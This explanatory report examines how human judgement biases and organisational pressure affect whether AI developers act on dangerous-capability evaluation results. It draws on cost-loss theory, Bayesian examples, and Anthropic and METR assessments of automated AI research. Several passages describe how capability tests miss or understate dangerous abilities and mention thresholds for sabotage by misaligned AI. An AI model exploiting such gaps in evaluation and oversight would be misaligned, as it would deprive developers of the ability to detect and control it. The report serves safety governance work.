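# Human judgement biases in deciding when AI dangerous-capability evaluations should trigger a response

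## From test result to decision: what is judged, and by whom

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. AI developers run these evaluations on new models before release, and sometimes during training. The leading developers have each published a safety framework, a policy listing the capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The possible responses are stronger safeguards, restricted access, a delayed release, or a pause in training.

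People decide whether a test result should trigger a response. They make this decision under uncertainty, often close to a launch date, and mostly about harms that have not happened yet. Research in other fields suggests that people in such positions err in fairly predictable directions. It is less certain how far this applies to AI developers, and the answer depends on exactly what they are judging.

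### Three tests and the thresholds behind them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tests of whether a model can supply sensitive information at each of five stages of making a biological weapon: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts developed the tests, which cover tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory processes. OpenAI also checks whether the model can use relevant tools directly, for example to order precursor materials online.

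A common cyber test is the capture-the-flag exercise. Testers hide a string of text (the "flag") in an isolated computer system and give the model a command line. The model passes if it breaks in and returns the string. This is easy to score, but developers worry about a much larger capability. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about its model Astra, describes the company's top cyber threshold. A model meets it if, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, without a human directing each step.

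The third example is automated AI research. The worry is that models could take over the work of AI researchers and speed up progress until nobody can check new systems properly. One early yardstick at Anthropic, described on its policy updates page (2026), was whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Such a task might be making a piece of training code run faster.

The threshold Anthropic now wants to detect can be crossed in two ways, and no eight-hour task measures either. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. It will also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress has doubled, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration looks likely.

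A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a framework calls for a response. Deciding where to set it is itself a judgement. Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold in both April and July 2026, and acknowledges in the policy's changelog that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Companies also differ in which risks they set thresholds for. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, while Anthropic's table has no separate entry for them and covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and sabotage by misaligned AI systems (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend).

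### One model, four steps

A developer might give a new model a hundred questions about laboratory troubleshooting, after deciding that 70 correct answers will count as a warning.

The first step is the **score**. The model gets 58 on a plain first run. When the testers let it reason at length before answering and keep the best of ten attempts at each question, the score rises to 74. This work, which testers call elicitation, draws out abilities that a model may not show when asked once. The score therefore depends on two human choices, which questions to ask and how much elicitation to do.

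OpenAI says it aims to approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract from a model. Its testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps). OpenAI still treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

Developers do not always try that hard. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including the best-of-several-attempts method that raised the imagined model's score from 58 to 74. The company believed the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low. It may well have been right, but it was estimating how much its own tests had missed.

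The next step is **interpretation**. Someone has to judge what it means that the imagined model has passed the warning line. The questions may have been too easy, or a novice who reads all the right answers might still fail in the laboratory. OpenAI calls its pre-set lines "indicative thresholds", and a score above one shows only that the model *may* have reached the real threshold. The company can then order a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study by an outside group.

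Karnofsky (2024) explained in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that an easy test is more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. A model that fails is very probably far from the threshold, but one that passes might be far below it or already past it. Easy tests therefore stop being informative just as models become good enough to worry about. As a backstop, Karnofsky proposed the "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biology, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon.

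Even if a model passed that test, this would not prove it dangerous, because succeeding under controlled conditions is not the same as raising risk in the world. But the developer would have no practical test left to run, and Karnofsky argued that it should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act on that assumption.

The **determination** is the formal judgement that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal group receives the scores in a report and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. The framework describes the result as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the scores alone do not decide it.

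In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force. In the same notice, it wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the model's sabotage risks rather than rely on those assessments alone.

If the experts who review the imagined model disagree about whether it has the capability, the same 74 correct answers can lead to different outcomes, depending on who has the burden of proof. Under a rule-out standard, the response applies unless the developer can show that the model lacks the capability, so the disagreement leads to stronger safeguards. Under a rule-in standard, the response applies only once someone has shown that the model has the capability, so the disagreement leads to an ordinary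 release.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a fairly clear rule-out standard. The company could deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, and company staff had to make that case.

The texts in force now are harder to classify. Anthropic will consider the automated-research threshold met "if we determine that" certain conditions hold, which reads like rule-in. Its sabotage threshold applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a system could do the damage, which is much closer to rule-out. OpenAI requires safeguards for models that reach a threshold, and its advisers may conclude that a model has not reached one when its scores stay under the indicative thresholds. But the company also promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to reach a threshold, before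 any formal finding. Much therefore depends on how the people applying these texts interpret them.

The last step is the **response**. For the imagined model, the developer could add filters that block dangerous biology questions, or give the unfiltered version only to vetted laboratories. It could also delay the release until the filters withstand a determined attack, or stop training.

OpenAI ties its responses to two capability levels. A model at the "High" level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level, which could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must also halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

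Since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its commitments to delay have depended partly on its competitors. It promises to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and a significant lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it does not yet match. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can therefore leave much of the response undecided.

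A developer can fail to respond to a dangerous model, which is a miss, or respond to a safe one, which is a false alarm. A false alarm quickly loses the developer revenue and annoys its customers. The harm from a miss falls largely on other people, and it may come late, or never if nobody exploits the model. Experience does not reliably correct either mistake. If the developer adds filters and no attack follows, the filters may have worked or there may have been nothing to stop.

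### Who decides

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers of the company's models and the case for continuing. The company publishes one every three to six months. Other staff criticise the draft, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that follow from it.

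Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a say in who sits on the board, normally receive the decision after the two officers have made it. The officers need their explicit approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. The board approves changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the trust.

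OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Its Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, reviews the test results and planned safeguards and makes recommendations, which OpenAI Leadership can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

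Under OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, a Preparedness team regularly reported the latest evidence to the advisory group. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

OpenAI's rules are also changing. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later it still used the April 2025 thresholds to classify Astra as Critical for cyber, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. In November OpenAI began a first phase of embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the company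 to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council reviewed and approved response plans, and the framework did not name an individual executive who signs them. Google has since revised the framework, so this description is older than those for Anthropic and OpenAI.

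At least at Anthropic and OpenAI, the company leaders who give final approval are also responsible for the product and its schedule. This is reasonable because only they can order a costly delay, but it also means that the people weighing the evidence have a stake in what it shows.

### Where the if-then idea came from

These frameworks descend from a 2023 proposal by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. METR argued that developers should state in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with their existing protections, and should stop scaling up if their models reached those capabilities before the protections improved. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024, named the general form the if-then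 commitment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if necessary to ensure this. By December 2024, he counted three companies with relatively detailed frameworks (Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and sixteen that had announced an intention to write one. He also observed that the companies had published little explanation of how they chose their thresholds, but he did not fault them for this, because thorough research might have taken years while the models kept improving.

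### Three biases

An if-then commitment fixes part of the decision in advance, but the people applying it still choose the tests, interpret the scores, judge whether the condition has been met and decide much of the response. Honest mistakes in these steps could go in either direction. A bias makes judgements lean repeatedly one way or depend on something other than the strength of the evidence. Complacency is a drop in perceived risk, after uneventful experience, that the evidence does not justify. The recency effect is the tendency to give the latest evidence more weight than its content warrants, whether it is alarming or reassuring. Organisational pressure is the influence of deadlines, rivals and the unwelcome consequences of a positive finding on the people judging, who often don't notice it.

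## What an unbiased decision would look like

Nobody can call a decision biased without saying which decision the evidence supported. Weather forecasters work this out with a simple method called the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to Ångström in 1922. An AI developer can use the same model to decide when a test result calls for a response, although some of the numbers required are hard to obtain.

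### The cost-loss rule

A road authority decides each evening whether to salt the roads. Salting costs an amount C, whether or not ice forms. If ice forms on unsalted roads, the accidents cost a larger amount L. With a probability P of ice, salting costs C, and leaving the roads alone costs P × L on average. The authority keeps its average costs lowest if it salts whenever

$$P > \frac{C}{L}$$

For an AI developer, let P be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of responding, and L the loss that responding would avoid. When P is above C/L, called the action point, the average loss from not responding is greater than the cost of responding. If C is 1 and L is 20, the action point is 5%. The developer should then respond to many models that are probably safe, because the loss from a miss is twenty times the cost of a false alarm.

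Different responses are justified at different probabilities of danger. A filter that causes a loss of 0.2 but would avoid a loss of 10 is worth adding once the probability of danger passes 2%. A pause in training that causes a loss of 5 but would avoid a loss of 20 is worth ordering only above 25%.

### What a test result should change

Suppose the developer's prior, meaning its belief before testing, is that 5% of models like its new one are dangerous. The developer's test flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones.

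Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 safe ones. So 40 of the 230 flagged models are dangerous, or about 17%. This is well above the action point of 5%, so the developer should respond to a flag even though about five flags in six are false alarms. Of the 770 unflagged models, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.3%. This is below the action point, so the developer should release them.

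Following the test in this way leads to a total loss of 430 across the 1,000 models, with 230 responses counted as 1 each and 10 misses as 20 each. Responding to every model would lead to a loss of 1,000, and so would responding to none.

If the developer's prior were 1% instead of 5%, a flag from the same test would raise the probability of danger to only about 3.9%, below the action point.

| Prior | Test result | Probability of danger | Decision at a 5% action point |
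|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Flag | 17% | Respond |
| 5% | No flag | 1.3% | Release |
| 1% | Flag | 3.9% | Release |
| 1% | No flag | 0.25% | Release |

Two experts could easily disagree about whether one model in twenty or one in a hundred is dangerous, and neither could prove the other wrong. With this test, whether the company responds depends on which estimate it uses.

The general condition follows from Bayes' rule. The likelihood ratio of a result is how much more often dangerous models produce it than safe ones do. For a flag in this example it is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds of danger, p/(1−p), by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after the test. At the action point, the odds of danger are C/(L−C), which here is 1 to 19. The developer should therefore respond when

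$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{C}{L-C}$$

With a prior of 5%, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so any evidence that points towards danger is enough. With a prior of 1%, it is about 5.2, so a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 is not enough.

*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the same condition for weather warnings and a matching one for clean results. In the example, a flag should lead to a response only if the prior is above about 1.3%, and a clean result should lead to a release only if the prior is below about 17%. If the prior is outside that range, the developer should do the same thing whatever the test finds. So a company that ignores a flag may be acting sensibly if it had good reason beforehand to think the danger very unlikely.

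### When to evacuate a city

Volcanologists face a similar choice, with much more to lose either way. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) worked out an action point for evacuating the area around Vesuvius.

Marzocchi and Woo inferred the value of a human life from an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000 to move out of the danger zone. With 3.5 people in a family, this came to about €8,600 per person. A long-term resident had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the authorities were implicitly paying about €860,000 per life saved. Marzocchi and Woo rounded this down to €800,000. They put the economic cost of a three-month evacuation at about €8,000 per person, one hundredth of the value of a life. They also estimated that the evacuation would save the lives of about one in ten evacuees if the volcano erupted. Dividing one hundredth by one tenth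 gives an action point of 10%.

Most scientists would not call a 10% chance of an eruption strong evidence, and Marzocchi and Woo observed that volcanologists tend to wait until the probability is reasonably high. Waiting protects scientists from being accused of raising a false alarm on thin evidence. But it is a poor policy for the people living on the volcano, who might find even a 5% chance intolerable.

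Marzocchi and Woo also asked when to wait for the next bulletin after the probability has passed the action point. Waiting saves the cost of an evacuation if the threat recedes, but fewer people get out in time if it grows. If the threat is equally likely to rise or fall and the action point is 10%, the authorities should wait only if the delay would leave less than an extra 10% of the population behind.

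An AI developer that orders more tests after a worrying score faces much the same choice. If it has not yet released the model, the extra tests mostly delay the release. If customers are already using the model, people remain exposed to any danger while the tests run.

The comparison with volcanoes is limited because AI developers have no similar record of catastrophes from which to estimate either P or L. Volcanologists can draw on past eruptions and on simulations of how far the hot gas and rock would travel, and Marzocchi and Woo still warned that the authorities might need to revise many of their figures substantially.

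### Tests that can only find danger

The developer in the example knew that its test caught 80% of dangerous models, but real developers have to estimate that figure. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when tests catch less than evaluators hope.

They place danger on a single scale. At each level on the scale, tests have a certain sensitivity, the rate at which they detect that a system has reached that level. The evaluators' estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test detects. Bova and colleagues assume that tests never raise false alarms, so this estimate can fall short of the true danger but never exceed it. If r(u) is the sensitivity at level u, the probability that tests miss the crossing of a threshold y\* by a system whose true level is y is

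$$\exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

Developers therefore make a miss less likely by adding sensitive tests above the threshold, but not by improving tests below it. In one illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and sensitivity drops sharply at 6 because nobody has built harder tests. Evaluators with highly sensitive tests below 6 still miss the crossing about 10% of the time, and those whose tests in that range are a quarter as sensitive miss it about 40% of the time. If the threshold is above the point where sensitivity drops, both groups miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

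Bova and colleagues chose these numbers only for illustration, and they acknowledge that the sensitivity of real evaluations is hard to infer. They use "bias" in the statistical sense, meaning the gap between the average estimate and the truth. Evaluators whose tests are biased in this sense can still judge well if they treat the result as a minimum and allow for what the tests may have missed.

A developer that doesn't make this allowance can make a serious mistake. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability that its model is dangerous, and believes that its test catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 20% of safe ones. A clean result then seems to lower the probability of danger to 2.7%, so the developer releases the model. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, the probability is actually 7.7%, and the developer should have responded.

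### Three faults that look the same from outside

Three hypothetical companies each have a 5% prior, a flag from the test in the worked example, and an action point of 5%. All three release their models.

The leaders of one company have convinced themselves that the prior probability of danger is 1%, so they think the chance of danger after the flag is 3.9%. This distorted probability makes releasing the model seem right to them.

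At another company, the leaders accept that the probability is 17% but count only the harm that would fall on the company itself. If that harm is 2 out of the total loss of 20, their action point shifts, and they respond only when the probability is above 50%.

The leaders of the last company accept both the 17% and the 5% but release anyway. They know they have a duty to respond and do not carry it out.

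Better tests would help the company with the distorted probability but might do little for the other two. Complacency and the recency effect mostly distort probabilities, while organisational pressure can produce any of these faults.

Psychologists can separate some of this in the laboratory with signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people judge uncertain signals. They measure how well someone can tell two kinds of signal apart, and they separately measure the person's criterion, which is how much evidence they require before giving one answer rather than the other. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, measure bias as the distance between a person's criterion and the one that would earn the most. Their formula for the best criterion reduces to the likelihood-ratio condition above when the payoffs are set by C and L.

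They applied it to an experiment in which people identified high and low tones, and correct answers for the high tone earned four times as many points. People should therefore have leaned towards answering "high" when unsure. On a scale where 0 meant no leaning and −0.4 was ideal, participants without symptoms of anxiety or low mood averaged −0.13, and those with symptoms averaged 0.05. Locke and Robinson note that healthy people commonly adjust too little. If AI developers do the same, they will treat misses and false alarms as closer to equally serious than they are. But deciding whether to delay a product is very different from identifying tones for points, so the finding may not apply to developers.

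People can also err towards caution. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) describes prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk, in which people give very small probabilities too much weight. This would produce false alarms about unlikely dangers.

Researchers cannot use signal detection theory to diagnose bias in an AI company's decisions directly. To estimate a person's criterion, they need many judgements by that person, and they need to know the right answer each time. A developer makes only a few determinations a year, and often nobody ever learns whether a model it released was dangerous. Even a well-measured criterion would not show whether someone had misjudged the prior or the stakes, because either mistake moves the criterion.

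An outsider could tell the three companies apart if each had written down its probability and its action point before deciding. Marzocchi and Woo argue that a formal rule leaves this kind of audit trail, which investigators can follow after a false alarm.

### Disputes about the numbers

Nobody knows L for an AI-assisted biological attack to within a factor of ten, and if two experts' estimates of L differ by a factor of ten, so will their action points. With C fixed at 1, raising L from 20 to 200 lowers the action point from 5% to 0.5%. A developer could therefore justify almost any decision by choosing a convenient L.

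This is a serious problem, but leaving the numbers out doesn't avoid it. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, point out that forecasters who give a plain yes or no are making hidden assumptions about their users' costs and losses. A company makes similar assumptions when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A rule-out standard works like a low action point, and a rule-in standard like a high one. A company can't use the cost-loss rule to find L, but it can use the rule to check whether it has assumed very different values of L for two similar models.

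If a competitor already offers an equally capable model, holding back avoids less harm, because attackers can use that model instead, and costs more, because customers can leave. L therefore falls and C rises. Suppose L falls from 20 to 5 in the worked example. The action point rises to 20%, and a flag that leaves a 17% chance of danger no longer justifies a response. This reasoning is sound for a single company that can't influence the others, but if every developer follows it, all of them release, and each uses the others' releases to justify its own. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and trustees when a case relies heavily on marginal risk, so someone at least has to examine the argument.

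False alarms may also do harm beyond the immediate delay. Roulston and Smith show that if people stop heeding warnings after too many false ones, the best threshold for acting can be above C/L. The effect is largest when people are moderately intolerant of false alarms and forecasters can often be highly confident. AI evaluators rarely have such confidence, so the adjustment may be small for them, though company leaders who have ordered several needless pauses might well hesitate to order another.

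Stephenson, however, gives a reason to accept more false alarms. The cost-loss rule minimises average losses, but a decision-maker may care more about avoiding a very large one. He modelled a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and costs ten times as much as protecting against it. Average losses were lowest when the forecaster gave false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, but the best rate for limiting the largest losses was 23%. This seems to me the stronger reason for a company worried about an irreversible catastrophe, although it makes the case for caution depend on how much one dislikes extreme losses.

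### Why the outcome doesn't settle it

People who judge companies by what happened after a release will often praise a reckless company and blame a careful one. A company that releases a model with a 17% chance of being dangerous will be lucky about five times in six, while one that releases a model with a 1.3% chance will occasionally be very unlucky.

People do judge decisions by their outcomes. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their outcomes. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person deciding, yet they rated the same decision more favourably when it ended well. The first experiment had only 20 participants. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, ran a preregistered replication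 of it with 692 participants and again found outcome bias. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other replication attempts.

Outcomes still provide some evidence about a company's judgement. If a company estimates a 1% chance of serious harm from each release, and one release in five causes it, the estimates are probably too low. But a single release, whether or not it causes serious harm, is weak evidence of whether the company judged well.

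### Which findings about bias to trust

Outcome bias replicated in a large study, but many well-known findings in psychology have failed to replicate. Feldman (2019), in *Mass Pre-Registered Replications Project of Classic Findings in Judgment and Decision-Making*, reported 39 completed replication attempts: 23 succeeded, 3 partly succeeded, 6 were inconclusive and 7 probably failed. So it isn't safe to assume that a textbook bias affects AI developers.

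Researchers concerned about AI risk have suggested several biases that might matter:

- **Illusion of control:** people overestimate their influence over events. A developer might put too much faith in its safeguards.
- **Optimism bias:** people think they are less at risk than their peers. A developer might think its own models safer than its rivals'.
- **Scope insensitivity:** people's valuations barely change when the size of a harm changes greatly. This would distort L rather than P.
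- **Escalation of commitment:** people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in.
- **Mere exposure:** people come to like things they encounter repeatedly, which for a developer would include its own model.

Presson and Benassi's 1996 meta-analysis of the illusion of control pooled 53 experiments, and Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of mere exposure pooled 208. But pooling doesn't correct for experiments that researchers never published because they found no effect. Even a single large, preregistered replication is better protected against this problem.

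The experiments also have to resemble the decision. Mere exposure makes people like something more, but an engineer can like a model and still judge its dangers correctly. Optimism bias concerns comparisons with other people, so a developer could wrongly rank its model as the safest in the industry and still estimate the absolute risk well. Scope insensitivity and escalation of commitment seem more relevant, since a developer has to value harms of very different sizes and has often spent heavily on a model before the tests begin. Findings on near misses and on the order in which people receive evidence also have to replicate and come from experiments that resemble the decision.

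## Why the evidence leaves room for bias

A capability test helps a developer decide only if dangerous models and safe ones tend to get different results. In the worked example, the test flagged 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, so a flag raised the probability of danger from 5% to 17%. As models improve, the test flags more of the safe ones too. If it flagged 98% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, a flag would raise the probability only from 5% to 5.4%. The result would barely change what the people deciding already believed, so any bias in that belief would carry over into their decision.

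A model has saturated a test when it scores so close to the top that the test can no longer distinguish it from a more capable model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk observed that all of the company's tests of automated AI research were close to saturation. He added, in a thread that wunan copied to the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research.

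### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Under the threshold in force at the time, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company.

Anthropic wrote in the system card, a document that developers publish with a new model, that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests, so they no longer helped to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In one test, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. Anthropic considered a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to about 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold in its best attempt with an experimental scaffold. A model that could replace a researcher might well get such a score, but so might one that is superb at tuning short programs and can't tell when an experiment has gone wrong.

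Anthropic therefore based its determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The details come from METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared the survey questions. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven people chose the least alarming answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave a more alarming answer.

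Anthropic messaged those five directly. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in its February Risk Report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR thought it more accurate to say that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

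The wording of the answers caused a larger problem. People who put the chance at 1% or at 45% would both have ticked "unlikely". With an action point of 5%, the lower estimate would favour an ordinary release and the higher one a response, so even sixteen sincere answers of "unlikely" could not have settled whether to respond. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", meaning below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

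The follow-up could also have biased the result, because Anthropic questioned only the people who gave alarming answers. If two of the eleven others had also misread the question, and had been thinking of a harder threshold than the real one, their mistakes would have stayed in the result while Anthropic removed the mistakes in the other direction. METR also thought people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, though it had read only summaries of the conversations.

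METR had smaller complaints about the survey's framing. Its title named the threshold, and its opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input in ruling the threshold in or out. The heading above the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which might have led staff to say that the model lacked them.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of science. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. It also objected that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dangerous acceleration. Progress could still speed up enormously if models wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people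 only chose the direction of research.

The survey does not prove that Anthropic wanted a particular answer. People do misread survey questions, and checking surprising answers is sensible, though checking all sixteen would have been better. Anthropic also disclosed the five doubtful answers itself. It wrote its separate *Sabotage Risk Report* to the standard that a positive finding would have required, so less depended on the survey. That report puts the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible".

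Staff gave less reassuring answers about the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to its April 2026 system card, one of 18 staff thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of scaffolding work. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed them with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but this time it did not hold the discussions. It determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them.

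### How well people judge their own speed

METR had a particular reason to distrust staff surveys, because experienced programmers in a randomised trial it ran in 2025 were wrong about whether AI was helping them. Becker, Rush, Barnes and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

The researchers recruited 16 developers of well-known open-source software, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use any AI tools they wanted or none. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI.

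The study had so few developers that the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, and its setting was unusual. The projects were on average ten years old and contained more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The programmer Willison thinks the most important factor was that the developers already knew their code deeply, which left the AI less to contribute.

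When METR tried to repeat its randomised trial with newer AI tools, improvements in the tools made the results harder to interpret. Developers returning from the original study seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but neither estimate could exclude a small slowdown. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so METR regards its new estimates as a likely lower bound on the speedup.

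It isn't obvious what the trial implies for the Opus 4.6 survey, because the developers overestimated the AI. If Anthropic's staff make the same mistake, they will tend to say too readily that a model can replace a researcher, which makes an answer of "unlikely" more reassuring. The trial is therefore evidence that such judgements are unreliable, but not that they lead people to miss dangerous capabilities. Estimating how long a task took is also different from predicting what a model could do after three months of improvements. METR was especially doubtful about such predictions from people who had spent little time with the model.

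Other self-reports have kept rising. In a survey of 349 technical workers, summarised on METR's *Featured Research* page, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. The same people told METR (2026) that AI had multiplied their speed by 3, though METR sees tentative reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic staff put the gain from Opus 4.6 at a median factor of 2. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people from the company's research teams, in which the median answer was that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about 4. Todd is sceptical and cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who put the real multiplier for labour productivity at about 1.6.

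### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has focused less on whether a model can match entry-level researchers and more on whether AI progress has doubled. The results have still depended heavily on who measured progress and how, even though the new criterion looks easier to measure.

Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly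 two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at a factor of at least 1.5 in that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It raised the estimate to about 1.7 in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

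METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and about 15 interviews. It compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025 on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

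Anthropic's and METR's conclusions are closer than they look. METR counted models that Anthropic had not released, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this is why METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card. METR's figure also covers acceleration from every cause. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7, so the overall pace could double without AI alone doubling it.

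However, Anthropic's policy requires only that automation is *plausibly* a *substantial* cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal opinion. That week, Anthropic had written in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

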